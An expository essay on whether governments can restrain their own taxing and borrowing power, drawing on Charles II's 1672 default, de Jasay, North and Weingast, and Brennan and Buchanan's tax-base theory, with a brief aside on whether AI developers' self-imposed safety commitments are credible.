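# Can a government that holds the power to tax restrain itself, and can anyone restrain the developers of powerful AI?

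## What it means for a government to limit itself

A government limits itself when it follows a rule that it has the power to break and would gain from breaking. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long disagreed over whether any government can keep doing this, and over what explains it when one does. The usual example is a king who borrows money and promises to repay it, but who commands the only courts and soldiers that could make him pay.

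### A king's debt

Charles II of England, who took the throne in 1660, was a borrower of this kind. Parliament had promised him £1,200,000 a year, from which he had to pay for the navy, army, judges and ambassadors as well as his own household. The taxes it assigned him yielded only £800,000 to £900,000 in an average year, according to the editor's introduction to British History Online's *Calendar of Treasury Books, Volume 3, 1669-1672* (1908). His Treasury borrowed to fill the gap. From 1667 it gave lenders paper orders, which promised payment from a particular tax. Clerks registered the orders by date so that no favourite could be paid before his turn, and a holder could sign his order over to someone else. London's goldsmiths, who acted as bankers, took the orders in bulk, using money they owed to many other people.

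In January 1672, short of money for a war against the Dutch, Charles suspended payment on the orders for a year. He later extended the suspension indefinitely. He owed the bankers more than £1.1 million, more than his assigned taxes raised in an average year. The default was selective, since many private lenders continued to receive their money.

The bankers had little recourse. Getzler (2025) explains in *Monstrans de droit, Petition of Right, and Liability for Crown Debt* that nobody could sue the king in his own courts without his permission. A subject could petition him to let a claim proceed, and from about 1300 custom strongly favoured his agreeing, but he could still refuse. According to Bracton, a thirteenth-century legal treatise, subjects whose king refused could only wait for him to face "God the Avenger". Even a creditor who won his case could not imprison the Crown for debt or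 have a sheriff seize its goods.

In 1677 Charles replaced his old promise to the bankers with a new one. He and his heirs would pay them 6 per cent a year on the debt for ever, out of the excise (a tax on goods such as beer), without any further royal order. Robert Williamson accepted £60 a year on these terms in exchange for £1,000 that the banker Sir Robert Vyner owed him. He received the payments up to March 1683, and then they stopped. In 1690, after a revolution had driven out Charles's brother and successor, James II, Williamson sued and won. The new government appealed. Nearly all the judges who advised on the appeal sided with Williamson. The exception was Sir George Treby, chief justice of the Common Pleas, who had been the Crown's lawyer when the case began. Treby thought the grant valid but denied that the court could order money out of the Treasury. The minister who presided,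 Lord Keeper Somers, reversed the judgment on much the same ground.

Williamson's lawyer, Samuel Dodd, complained to the House of Lords in *Inter Robertum Williamson, Quer' Et Mr. Attorn' General, Deft* that this left his client with a right but no remedy. The Lords found for the creditors. The House of Commons then delayed approving the money, and in 1701 Parliament passed an act that cut the interest to 3 per cent and returned none of the capital. *Diary of a Default*, a chapter in a history of the episode, puts the final resolution 34 years after the king first stopped paying.

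### The terms of the problem

A state is the organisation that can compel everyone in a territory to obey and that no rival inside the territory can overpower. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes this as a comparative advantage in coercion and notes that rulers who lost it soon ceased to be rulers. The government is the set of people and offices that run the state at a given time. Its power to tax is its legal and practical ability to take resources from people without their individual consent. The legal and practical abilities can differ. Charles II, for example, had a legal claim to £1,200,000 a year but could collect only two thirds to three quarters of it.

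A constitution is the set of rules for who may make rules, how, and within what limits. Some countries keep most of these rules in one document, but England's were spread across statutes, court decisions and custom.

Self-restraint means keeping to a limit that one could break and would gain from breaking. A king who is too weak to collect a tax is not restraining himself by leaving it uncollected, and neither is a king who lowers a tax because the lower rate brings in more money.

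The commitment problem arises when people do not believe a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop him. Suppose a king asks lenders for £100 and promises to repay £106 in a year. If no one can force him to pay, he will be £106 better off by defaulting, and the lenders can work this out before they lend. If they put the chance of default at one in four, they must ask for about £141 to expect the same return, and the larger sum makes default more tempting. At some point they refuse to lend at all. Both sides would have been better off with the loan, and the king may have fully intended to repay it, but he cannot prove his intention because he has power over the courts.

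A king who hopes to borrow again has a reason to repay his loans. He most needs money in wartime, but North and Weingast point out that his reason to repay is weaker then, because a ruler fighting for survival cares little about his credit ten years on.

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. In private life, the penalty for breaking a promise comes mostly from courts. A sovereign has no court above it, and if it appointed one, someone would then have to restrain that court. A sovereign therefore needs a self-enforcing rule, which those able to break it have reason to keep even without an enforcer above them. Williamson's annuity failed because the people who controlled the money lost nothing by ignoring it, even though the king's lawyers had drafted it in the strongest terms they could find.

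These definitions are in some tension. Self-restraint requires that the government would gain from breaking the limit, but under a self-enforcing rule, a government that breaks the limit loses on balance. Counting the gain before any punishment can reconcile them. Still, if a government keeps its word only because others would punish it, they may be the ones limiting it.

### Weingast's dilemma

In 1993, the political scientist Barry Weingast described the underlying difficulty, which is that a government strong enough to protect property rights is also "strong enough to confiscate the ..." (quoted in Apolte, 2007, *Why Brennan and Buchanan are wrong (after all)*).

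A government needs courts whose orders people obey and officers who can overcome resistance if it is to protect a merchant's warehouse from thieves and make his customers pay their debts. It can use the same courts and officers against the merchant. Dodd made a similar complaint on Williamson's behalf when he argued that it would be hard if the Court of Exchequer could help the king against a subject but could not help a subject who held a good title against the king. Weakening the government does not remove the danger, because a government too weak to rob the merchant is probably too weak to stop his neighbours from robbing him.

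The dilemma concerns what a government is able to do and leaves open whether it will do it. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, sees the way out in limited government, meaning political institutions that credibly commit the state to honour economic and political rights. Apolte regards the dilemma as still unsolved. There is some room for hope because a state's strength depends on whom it opposes. A state that can easily overpower any one merchant may be unable to overpower all the merchants and its own unpaid soldiers combined.

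### Why taxation is the test case

Governments find it harder to restrain themselves in taxation than in most other uses of power, and their failures are easier to see. One reason is that taxation is compulsory. A taxpayer who distrusts the king cannot withhold his money as a lender can, so his distrust does nothing to hold the rate down. The power to tax can also be open-ended. In a judgment in *Records of Judicial Cases (1606-21)* on the king's power to lay duties on trade, the court left the amount of the duty to the wisdom of the king, as a matter "not to be disputed by a subject".

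A tax limit is also measurable. Anyone with the figures can check whether a government has raised a tax rate above a 20 per cent ceiling, unlike a promise to respect liberty, where people can argue endlessly over whether the government has kept it.

Finally, taxes pay for the collectors, judges and soldiers who bring in more taxes. A government that breaks a tax limit therefore becomes better able to defend the breach, unlike one that breaks a promise about, say, school holidays. *The Power to Tax* (1980), by the economists Brennan and Buchanan, has as an epigraph the American chief justice John Marshall's remark that "the power to tax involves the power to destroy".

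But checking whether a government has kept to its limits requires looking at borrowing and default as well as the tax code. Charles II had accepted parliamentary control of taxation as a condition of his return to the throne, and Getzler describes how he then turned to borrowing, which Parliament did not control. When he stopped repaying, he took more than a million pounds from the bankers without their consent. This was a tax in substance, though Parliament never voted for it and it didn't show up in any tax rate.

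### Character, incentives and rule-making

People who say that no one can trust a government with power may mean different things. Another of Brennan and Buchanan's epigraphs comes from Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French political philosopher, who wrote that everyone who has power tends to abuse it until he meets limits. This sentence leaves open whether the fault lies in the person, the temptations of his position, or the lack of anything to stop him.

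One claim is that power changes the people who hold it, as in Lord Acton's dictum that power tends to corrupt, or that it attracts people who were already bad. On this view, the bankers lost their money because of Charles's character, and Getzler does mention his lavish court and imperial wars. If the claim is true, the remedy is to put different people in office or to keep them there for less time. Short terms help if power corrupts slowly, but they help much less if office attracts the wrong people, because another bad ruler replaces each one who leaves. In that case, the remedy has to start with how a country selects its rulers.

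A separate claim is that ordinary people in office have incentives to overreach. Weingast describes a family of economic models in which political institutions give officials goals that often diverge from the welfare of citizens. The officials in these models need not be wicked. The editor of the Treasury records explained the default of 1672 in similar terms. He praised the zeal of the king's officials, calculated that the assigned taxes fell £300,000 to £400,000 short of ordinary peacetime spending every year, and asked how any government could have avoided default. He may have been too kind to Charles, who chose to fight the Dutch. But if he was right, an honest king in the same position would also have stopped payment, and replacing Charles would not have helped. The remedy is to change what office-holders stand to gain or lose, for instance through adequate revenue, audits, elections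 or penalties.

The remaining claim is that rules cannot bind the body that makes them. When Parliament cut the bankers' interest in 1701, it broke no law, because its act was the law. Getzler raises the same worry about the older procedure, in which the Crown judged a debt that it owed. Better people would not solve this problem, and neither would better incentives if the legislature can repeal them whenever they work against its interests. A remedy would have to put the rule beyond the control of the body it limits, by requiring a second body's consent to any change or by leaving other people able to resist. If no such arrangement can last, the only option left is to give the body less power in the first place.

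People can easily confuse the remedies for these problems. A just king solves the problem of character for one reign, but lenders still cannot tell whether his heir will honour a thirty-year debt. If a country entrenches a strict tax limit, officials with the old incentives may simply borrow instead. Conversely, selfish rulers may behave tolerably well for generations if someone can always make them regret doing otherwise.

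### The three positions, and why AI companies come into it

The main theories of limited government differ mostly over whether rules can bind a government and what makes those rules last. The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay argues that a government cannot bind itself, because whoever can enforce a rule can also set it aside. Brennan and Buchanan argue that citizens can restrain even a government that takes all the revenue it can, if they fix in advance what it may tax. North and Weingast argue that limits last when people other than the ruler can punish the ruler for breaking them.

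The question also arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI systems among the most capable of the day. Such a company may promise not to train or release a system that it considers too dangerous. If it wrote the promise, judges its own compliance and can amend the text, outsiders are in roughly the same position as the goldsmiths, and competition gives the company a reason to train or release the system anyway. Here too, the founders' good character, the pressure from investors and the company's freedom to rewrite its own policy are separate matters that call for separate remedies.

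Unlike a king, a company cannot tax, and the state it operates under can enforce limits on it by fining it or shutting it down. But a state that took control of the most capable AI systems would add them to the courts and soldiers it already commands. If those systems could do the work of its clerks and soldiers, or produce the wealth it now has to collect from taxpayers, the state would depend less on people who might otherwise restrain it by refusing to serve or pay.

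## The case that a government cannot bind itself

The French jurist Jean Bodin argued in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576) that a sovereign, the person or assembly with the highest power in a state, is not subject to its own laws. He held that a law is the sovereign's command, and that nobody can command himself because he can withdraw the command whenever he likes. Bodin did think that princes were bound by God's law and by their contracts, and that they needed consent for new taxes. But he denied that subjects could lawfully punish a sovereign who ignored these duties.

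The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the same point in *Leviathan* (1651). A sovereign who finds a law troublesome can repeal it, and "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Hobbes also argued that putting a court above the sovereign would not solve the problem, because a judge with the power to punish the sovereign would be the real sovereign and would need a judge of his own, and so on without end. He meant his argument to apply to assemblies as well as kings, so it covers the Parliament that cut the bankers' interest in 1701.

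The fullest modern version of this argument is in de Jasay's *Against Politics* (1997), a collection that includes his 1989 essay on whether limited government is possible. He restated it in 2008 in *Government, Bound or Unbound?*, the opening essay of an online debate at Cato Unbound. Hobbes thought people needed a sovereign because they could not otherwise trust each other to keep agreements. De Jasay replied that if people cannot keep agreements without an enforcer, they cannot keep the agreement that creates the enforcer either.

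In *Anthony de Jasay and the Political Economy of the State*, a discussion by Kliemt, Coyne and colleagues (2015), the American political scientist Michael Munger illustrated the difficulty with a story about a guard dog. A homeowner and a roofer who do not trust each other hire a dog called Zed to bite whichever of them breaks their contract. One day Zed is on the sofa with the homeowner's whisky and gun, claiming to own the house, and there is no second dog to stop him.

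### The chain of punishments

De Jasay's 2008 argument starts from the nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin's principle that every legal rule needs another to punish people who break it. Suppose a constitution forbids the king to tax without consent. A second rule must require officials to punish him if he does. A third must require someone to punish those officials if they don't, and the chain never ends. A rule that required punishment for its own breach would not help, because it is the rule someone has just broken.

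H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, offered an answer to the logical part of this problem. He argued that a rule that refers partly to itself and partly to other things is logically sound, although a rule whose only content is that people must obey it gives them nothing to obey. Article V of the US Constitution is sound in this sense because it sets out how to amend every article of the Constitution, including itself.

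De Jasay accepts this but thinks a sound rule can still fail. Hart discussed a South African clause that protected the voting rights of the Cape's Coloured (mixed-race) citizens. Only a two-thirds vote of both houses of parliament, sitting together, could change it. The courts upheld the clause when the government first tried to bypass it. The government then enlarged the Senate in 1955, filled the new seats with its supporters, and won its two-thirds vote the next year.

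De Jasay argues that enforcement is the unsolved problem. If a king breaks a rule that limits him, he may repent and withdraw the offending order. If he doesn't, somebody must be able to use force against him, even if they are unlikely ever to do so. But the state claims a monopoly of force and the king controls that force, so enforcing the rule is left to the king himself.

The regress is logically sound, because a chain of legal penalties has to end with people who act for some reason other than fear of a further legal penalty. But we cannot deduce from this who these people are or whose side they will take. To conclude that nobody will restrain the king, de Jasay needs the factual premise that everyone able to use force answers to the king.

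De Jasay's own account of life without government shows why this premise matters. He believes that people kept rules against theft and broken promises long before there were states. When someone steals, the neighbours punish the thief without being ordered to, because they think preserving the rule is worth the trouble. The philosopher Hartmut Kliemt, who edited de Jasay's papers, objects that each neighbour would rather leave the punishing to the others, so de Jasay must assume that people have some inner motive to punish. But if neighbours have that motive to punish a thief, they might also have it to punish a king who steals. De Jasay can only reply that the king has more guns than they do, which is true in some cases but not all.

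### Functions and force

Many constitutions try to restrain the government by dividing it into a legislature, an executive and courts, as James Madison and the other framers did in the United States. De Jasay thinks this divides the government's functions but leaves its armed force under single control. Dividing that force would require armed bodies under separate control that could act against each other, and he finds it hard to imagine these inside a single government.

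Munger defended the separation of powers by comparing it to a nuclear weapon that three people must unlock with separate keys. In Cato Unbound's *The Possibility of Limited Government* (2008), de Jasay answered that only one of the three carries a gun. He conceded that this might matter only in theory in the United States, but thought it mattered a great deal in Pakistan, Venezuela and the African countries that had copied the American division of functions.

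A judge cannot stop a tank by signing an order, but the person who controls the tank is usually the head of an army, and his soldiers may refuse to fire. De Jasay's own examples suggest that whether they refuse varies from country to country.

De Jasay also gives cases in which governments did stay limited. For three or four centuries after Charlemagne's empire broke up, kings shared the means of violence with bishops, great landowners and towns. These groups changed sides so easily that attacking anyone's privileges was seldom worthwhile. The Habsburgs had much less to fear from their subjects, but he says their modest ambitions limited their rule, which he calls mostly a "lazy tyranny". He says the American government stayed limited until the First World War because so many farms and businesses could survive without its favour. He considered the Constitution more a symptom of this dispersed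 power than its cause.

These passages put him fairly close to North and Weingast, who also think limits depend on people outside the government. They also show he does not think limited government is impossible everywhere. In the 1989 essay he called it precarious and historically in retreat where the people are sovereign, and self-contradictory only under certain abstract assumptions. In 2008 he went further and called formal constitutional constraints "ultimately irrelevant".

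### Why a winning coalition loosens the rules

De Jasay's argument does not depend on greedy rulers. In the 1989 essay, he assumes that the government is a pure instrument of society and carries out whatever its citizens collectively choose. He still expects the citizens to dismantle the limits they inherit.

Some invented figures illustrate his reasoning. Ten citizens live under a constitution that forbids them to take one person's property and give it to another. They can amend it only if no more than one of them objects. Peter owns £900, Paul owns £500 and the other eight own £50 each. Peter and Paul can together block any amendment. The other eight therefore offer Paul a deal in which he keeps his own money and helps them divide Peter's. If Paul accepts, each of the nine gains £100.

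In a 2000 interview that Kliemt and colleagues reprint, de Jasay says this trick can split any blocking minority. Even if only two people are needed to stop a decision, the rest can bribe the poorer of them with the richer one's money. Only a veto for every person would prevent this, and de Jasay does not count that as collective choice.

He expects the process to continue until a bare majority can decide anything, because a smaller coalition has more people to take from and fewer members to share the proceeds. A coalition also never gains from a rule that closes off options, since it can always decline an option it dislikes. In 2008 he qualified this argument by adding that a government with a bare majority can lose office after a small shift in opinion. Governments therefore buy more support than a bare majority, although every extra supporter reduces the gain for the others.

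But Paul loses by this bargain, because once six votes out of ten are enough, six of the poorer citizens can take his £600, leaving him with nothing after he started with £500. De Jasay admits that a far-sighted Paul would stand by Peter, but replies that the merely rich have usually been willing to join alliances against the very rich. The argument from coalitions therefore depends on an observation about how people behave, for which he gives no examples. The poorer citizens may also have reasons for caution, because two of the eight will be outside the new majority of six.

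De Jasay gives another reason for governments to grow, even if nobody plots against Peter. A voter who wants a public library to stay open longer pays almost none of the extra cost. Voters therefore tend to ask for more of each service they use, while demand for less of any service is weaker. This seems plausible, but it is an empirical claim about voters and could be false, since some do notice their tax bills.

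Munger described a related process in Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008). Three of a town's five citizens like to swim, and they vote to build a pool that all five must pay for. The other two object that a town shouldn't vote on something like a pool, and the majority outvotes them on that too. De Jasay stresses that a majority can take a decision out of private hands in this way, but an individual cannot return it. Another majority could, though, so he needs to explain why majorities would return decisions less often than they take them.

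De Jasay's one piece of legal evidence was that, as far as he knew in 2008, no constitution then in force limited taxation. A presiding judge on Germany's Constitutional Court had interpreted the country's guarantee of property as capping a person's total taxes at half of their resources, but the court's other chamber had not supported him. De Jasay thought the general absence of tax limits gave his theory some tentative support. His claim about constitutions is empirical, so it has to be checked against the constitutions themselves.

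### Ulysses and his crew

People who think a government can bind itself often appeal to the story of Ulysses. In Homer's *Odyssey*, his ship has to pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and survive, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made this the standard picture of precommitment, which means restricting one's own future choices. On this view, a constitution lets a people protect itself, while calm, against what it may want when passions are high.

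De Jasay objects that Ulysses had his shipmates tie him up, because he could have untied his own knots. A government would also need others to bind it, and it is not obvious who they would be. If such people exist, they may want to give in to temptation as much as the government does. If they are much steadier than the government, de Jasay asks why they leave it in command. He prefers to compare a constitution to a chastity belt whose wearer can reach the key. The lock causes some delay, but the wearer can open it with the key, or call a locksmith if someone has thrown the key away.

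In Homer, Ulysses could rely on his crew to keep him tied to the mast because he had blocked their ears with wax, so the song did not tempt them. Restraining a government would similarly require people who are strong enough to resist it and who gain nothing when it breaks its limits. Soldiers and tax collectors are strong enough, but they may gain from an unlawful tax because it may fund their wages.

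Elster later warned, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that treating a society as one large person can be misleading. Ulysses restricts himself, but the people who write a constitution often want to restrict others, such as their political opponents or a later generation. Ulysses also had ropes and a crew to hold him, while a society has nothing outside itself to do so. De Jasay's objection is about enforcement, whereas Elster also doubts that much self-binding occurs. If he is right, we should ask why the opponents and later generations accept the restrictions.

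Munger thinks the comparison is better than de Jasay allows. Ulysses gave up the power to have all his orders obeyed, and he was better off for it. Munger argues in Cato Unbound that English kings could similarly borrow at reasonable rates because others could make them repay, while French kings were too powerful for lenders to trust. A ruler may therefore want limits on his own power.

De Jasay answered that the French kings knew a default would frighten off their bankers. The kings had trouble borrowing because long wars had ruined them, and he thought their excessive power was at most a remote cause. He agreed that restraint can benefit a government, but he asked whether any rules could stop a government from doing something it wanted to do or believed it had to do. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he compared a constitution to a vow, which lasts only as long as the person who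 made it chooses to keep it.

Munger's argument is a good reply to the claim that limits always go against a government's interests, but it does not explain how the limits survive once the ruler changes his mind. Munger himself treats that as a separate problem. He later posted a short message saying that he agreed with de Jasay and had only been trying to illustrate his point.

### The limits that de Jasay accepts

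De Jasay's 2008 essay also describes several things that do restrain governments. One is that high taxes drive away skilled workers and capital, so the rate that raises the most money this year may raise less than a lower rate would over a longer period.

Suppose a high tax rate brings in £100 million this year but drives away a tenth of the tax base every year, while a lower rate brings in a steady £90 million. Over five years, the high rate raises about £410 million and the lower one £450 million. De Jasay compares a government that chooses the lower rate to a drinker who rations his whisky to save his liver. A government that instead tries to stop the tax base from leaving may make it leave faster or, with very severe controls, end up like East Germany.

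But this isn't strictly self-restraint, and it depends on how long the government expects to stay in power. Over two years the high rate raises £190 million and the low rate £180 million, so a government that expects to lose the next election may prefer the high rate.

Panic among voters can also restrain a government. According to de Jasay, British governments of both parties expanded welfare and gave in to strikes between 1945 and 1979, while the pound fell and the country had to turn to the International Monetary Fund. By 1979 voters were frightened enough to elect Margaret Thatcher, whom they associated with austerity. He suggests that voters normally care more about the present than the future and that panic briefly reversed this. Even if he is right about the election, panic restrains a government only after much of the damage has happened. His explanation is also hard to test, since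 one can attribute almost any surprising election result to panic afterwards.

He also speculates that American politicians held spending down because they relied on rich donors, though he admits this may not be the real cause. Public spending was then around 35 per cent of national income in the United States and about 55 per cent in France and Scandinavia.

Taboo is the exception that matters most to de Jasay's theory. He says that for about 150 years before the ideas of the economist John Maynard Keynes spread, most people believed that repeated budget deficits would ruin a country. They didn't judge each deficit on its merits, and their belief largely restrained governments. Once people started to reason about deficits, interest groups could bargain over them. In the 1989 essay, he tells how the people of Medina feared that speculators would corner a poor millet crop and asked the Prophet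 Muhammad to fix the price. Muhammad refused indignantly because only God could do that.

A taboo is a real case of self-restraint, but it is hard to create on purpose. Voters who are persuaded to believe in balanced budgets because of the benefits have a reason to drop the belief when the benefits seem smaller. De Jasay concedes that perhaps only luck can give a society the right taboos. Sheldon Richman, in FEE's *Anthony de Jasay on Limiting Power* (2007), disliked defending liberty with unreasoning belief. He hoped people could instead learn to see respect for others' rights as part of living well, though this limit would still come from what people believe.

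### Barnett and Gaus

Randy Barnett, an American constitutional lawyer, argued in his Cato Unbound reply that limits on government must be possible because the US government observes some. Congress has not used all the power that the Supreme Court would probably allow it. Barnett accepted, however, that the Constitution had failed to keep the government within the limits its framers set. He wanted to restore the original text as later amended. Ideally, he would also let people choose between competing legal systems, as they choose between insurers, so that they could leave a bad one without moving house.

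De Jasay replied that American voters had spent two centuries electing people who moved away from the original Constitution, and he asked what would make them stop. He expected one of Barnett's competing protection firms to become dominant and then to protect its customers against everyone except itself. He took the idea of a dominant firm from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Barnett objected that Nozick had argued only that such a firm could arise without violating anyone's rights, not that one would. This corrects the reading of Nozick but does not show that de Jasay's prediction is wrong. Barnett's opening point is harder to dismiss because it treats limited government as a matter of degree, so a constitution that has lost some of its limits but kept others is still relevant.

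The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued against the assumption that people in politics follow their interests. He cited psychological research in which even young children accept that a teacher can cancel a convention but not a moral rule. Gaus concluded that citizens will resist a government that violates their moral beliefs, as when people opposed American rules permitting torture. He thought that the welfare state had grown beyond the old limits because most voters believed that fairness required it.

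De Jasay answered that if moral feelings count as part of what people want, the theory can explain any choice they make, so nothing can refute it. An outsider can at least identify people's material interests. He added that both theories predict the same result, a majority that takes money from the rich.

Gaus pointed out that experimenters had tested for fairness and found that it affects people's choices. He also argued that if voters followed only their interests, poorer majorities would take far more from the rich than they do. They may hold back because many people on low incomes think that high earners deserve their money. Gaus seems to be right on these empirical questions. De Jasay himself had called taboo perhaps the strongest limit on government, and taboo is not a form of self-interest. But voters' morals will not necessarily protect taxpayers, because the sense of fairness that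 makes people oppose torture may also lead them to support higher taxes.

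## The case for tax limits fixed in advance

Brennan and Buchanan expect no more of governments than de Jasay does, but they think citizens can protect themselves by choosing the tax rules before a government starts to use them. They assume voters have little control over taxes once a government is in office. They mainly recommend limiting the tax base, meaning the income, goods or activities that the government may tax.

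### Choosing rules without knowing one's place

The citizens in this theory choose a constitution without knowing how rich they will be, what they will want to buy or how much they will use public services, though they know roughly how incomes and tastes will vary across the community. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of ignorance a veil. A brewer would oppose a beer tax, but someone who doesn't know whether he will be a brewer has reason to ask which rules would suit the whole community. Real people partly share this ignorance when they choose rules that will last for decades.

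The citizens also don't know whether they will end up governing or paying. Brennan and Buchanan give three reasons why someone with an equal chance of every position would object to heavy taxes, even though he might be the ruler who gains from them. Most people would not accept a large chance of paying in return for a small chance of ruling. People also lose more from taxes than the government collects, because they give up work or purchases that they would have valued. And if holding office is very profitable, people will waste resources fighting over it.

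### Why they assume the worst

In the Leviathan model, the government takes as much revenue as its rules allow. Brennan and Buchanan offer the model mainly as a precaution and do not claim that any official consciously aims at this. In the same way, people who live by a river may build flood defences even if the chance of a flood is only one in a hundred each year. Brennan and Buchanan also quote the philosopher David Hume's advice that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave.

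In a 1998 foreword to Brennan and Buchanan's book, Brennan explained that economists who gave advice on taxes already treated the government as a benevolent despot, free to adopt whatever policy it liked. He and Buchanan also treated it as a despot but did not assume it was benevolent.

A tax limit may stop an honest government from raising money that people want it to spend. Like a flood defence, it is worth having only if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs what people give up for it. Citizens can learn from the worst case how bad things could get, but they need more than that to decide how much to give up to avoid it.

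### Why elections might not be enough

If every citizen could veto every tax, the government could never make anyone worse off. Brennan and Buchanan think unanimous agreement would be far too hard to reach, and that majority rule protects people much less. They adapt an example from the economist Anthony Downs, who modelled political parties as competitors for votes. Three voters have £300 between them, and one party promises each of them £100. A second party, announcing its policy later, can win by promising £101 to two voters and nothing to the third. It can keep the remaining £98.

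If both parties announce their policies at the same time, they have to worry more about being outbid. Brennan and Buchanan argue that each would still keep something for itself, because a party that kept nothing would gain nothing by winning. The parties might also collude. The example leaves out the next election, when voters could punish whoever took the £98. But permanent officials do not face elections, and they are often the only people who can supply a public service or expert advice about it. Voters also have little reason to study policy closely, since it takes time and most of the benefit of an informed vote goes to other people.

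Brennan and Buchanan support their suspicions with the growth of American government, which spent 7 per cent of national product in 1902 and well over 30 per cent by 1970. They concede this does not prove that government became too large, since voters may have wanted the growth. The 1902 figure also fits the Leviathan model poorly, because a government that took all it could would probably have taken more than 7 per cent. Constitutional limits may partly explain the low figure, since the federal government could not levy a general income tax until an amendment in 1913. But the states faced no such ban and still raised little from income taxes. Brennan and Buchanan admit they cannot explain why elections would have restrained governments less over time.

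### How a narrow base limits revenue

Suppose people earn £100 million from all their activities when there is no tax, and they earn less as the tax rate rises. If the rate is t, the base is £100(1 − t) million and revenue is £100t(1 − t) million. The government collects nothing at a rate of zero or at 100 per cent, when nobody earns anything. Revenue peaks at £25 million when the rate is 50 per cent, so a Leviathan government chooses that rate.

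Now suppose the constitution lets the government tax only half of these activities. The base starts at £50 million and, as the tax rate rises, shrinks twice as fast in percentage terms, because people can switch to the untaxed half. The base is now 50(1 − 2t), so revenue is 50t(1 − 2t), which peaks at £6.25 million when the rate is 25 per cent. Halving the base alone would halve the maximum revenue, and the switching halves it again.

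| Tax rate | Revenue from the broad base (£m) | Revenue from the narrow base (£m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.00 | 4.00 |
| 25% | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 40% | 24.00 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 0 |

The government in this example stops at 25 per cent because a higher rate would raise less money. The constitution does not mention a rate.

Brennan and Buchanan's general formula is R = tY₀(1 − ηt), where R is revenue, t is the tax rate, Y₀ is the size of the base without a tax, and η measures how fast the base shrinks as the rate rises. Revenue peaks at Y₀/(4η), when t = 1/(2η). The broad base has Y₀ = 100 and η = 1, and the narrow base has Y₀ = 50 and η = 2.

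The formula also shows that a small tax base gives little protection if people cannot avoid the tax by leaving it. A government that could tax only land might take most of its value, because landowners cannot move their fields. Brennan and Buchanan see a similar danger in taxes on wealth, since people cannot undo years of saving when the rate goes up. They think a maximum rate may make sense for these taxes.

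The citizens want some public services, so they do not want revenue to be as low as possible. Suppose they want £5 million of services and expect officials to spend 80 per cent of revenue on them. They need a base that yields at most £6.25 million, as the narrow base does. With the broad base, officials would spend £20 million on services, four times what the citizens wanted, and keep £5 million for themselves.

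### Why standard tax theory favours broad bases

Most economists who wrote about taxes gave the opposite advice. They took the amount of revenue as given and looked for the taxes that would distort people's choices least. Such distortions cause a deadweight loss, which is what people lose by avoiding a taxed activity, on top of the money the government collects.

The same example shows why they preferred broad bases. A government can raise £6.25 million from the broad base with a rate of about 6.7 per cent, causing a deadweight loss of about £0.22 million. Raising the same amount from the narrow base requires a rate of 25 per cent and causes a loss of about £3.1 million, roughly 14 times as much.

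Brennan and Buchanan accept this reasoning but deny that a government with the broad base would stop at 6.7 per cent. In their view, it would raise the rate to 50 per cent, collecting £25 million and causing a deadweight loss of £12.5 million. When the base shrinks in a straight line as the rate rises, as it does here, the loss at the revenue-maximising rate is always half the revenue. Taxing a base that can yield more money therefore also causes a larger loss at that rate. The disagreement is about whether a government would raise more money if it had more things to tax.

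Brennan and Buchanan disagree with standard tax theory most sharply about lump-sum taxes, which people owe whatever they do. In standard theory these taxes are ideal because nobody changes his behaviour to avoid them. Brennan and Buchanan think this makes them dangerous, because a Leviathan government could use them to take everything.

They also defend loopholes and uniform rates. Suppose Ann and Ben would each earn £100 without a tax, but Ben can avoid taxed work twice as easily. A government that could set separate rates would charge Ann 50 per cent and Ben 25 per cent, and collect £37.50. If it had to charge both the same rate, it would choose one third and collect £33.33. Ann pays less because Ben can avoid taxed work. In the usual analysis, she would pay more, because the government would have to replace the revenue it lost from Ben. Ben's rate rises under the uniform rule, but behind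 the veil nobody knows whether they will be Ann or Ben.

### Making a selfish king build roads

A limit on how much revenue a king can raise does not stop him from spending all of that revenue on palaces. Brennan and Buchanan suggest letting him tax only things that people want more of when he provides a public service.

Suppose a king cares only about the money he has left over and may tax only cars. Few people will buy cars without roads. If he spends £16 million on roads, he collects £40 million in car taxes. If he spends £25 million, he collects £50 million, and if he spends £36 million, he collects £60 million. He spends £25 million, because that leaves him £25 million, while either of the other choices leaves him £24 million. If his revenue didn't depend on roads, he would build none.

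Under ordinary earmarking, a law requires the government to spend a tax on a particular purpose, and someone has to enforce that law. A king who can tax only cars builds roads for his own profit, so no one has to enforce the spending. But someone still has to stop him from taxing other things.

The taxed good must depend heavily on the public service, and people must buy enough of the good to fund the service. A tax on car air conditioners would not pay for a road network. A tax poorly matched to the service can also reward bad service. From 1974, part of the American federal petrol tax went to urban public transport, and Brennan and Buchanan argued that transport officials could gain by providing less of it, since more people would then drive and pay the tax. They did not try to show that every public service has a suitable tax.

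### Competition between jurisdictions

People can also escape a tax by moving. Brennan and Buchanan start from the economist Charles Tiebout's model, in which households choose between towns by comparing their taxes and services. If moving cost nothing and people didn't care where they lived, no town could charge more than its services were worth. In practice, someone who would give up £3,000 a year to stay near his family could pay about that much extra. Towns with sunny beaches or oil could also charge more.

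They therefore favour a federal system with many local governments, although very small ones may be costly to run and may provide services that benefit people elsewhere. They would let local governments use broad taxes but confine the central government to narrow ones, because people cannot easily leave the country. They note that most countries do roughly the opposite. They also oppose having the central government collect a uniform tax and share out the revenue, which they compare to a cartel because people can no longer find a lower tax by moving.

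Their theory predicts that, other things being equal, government will be smaller where local governments do more of the taxing and spending. The American economist Wallace Oates tested this in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), using a sample of 43 countries and another of American states. He found no significant relationship between centralisation and the size of government in either sample.

Later results were mixed. Michael Nelson (1987) found some support for the prediction among the American states when he separated general-purpose local governments from those with a single function, such as running schools. Kevin Forbes and Ernest Zampelli, in *Is Leviathan a Mythical Beast?* (1989), found that American counties with more rivals in the same metropolitan area had larger governments, the opposite of the prediction.

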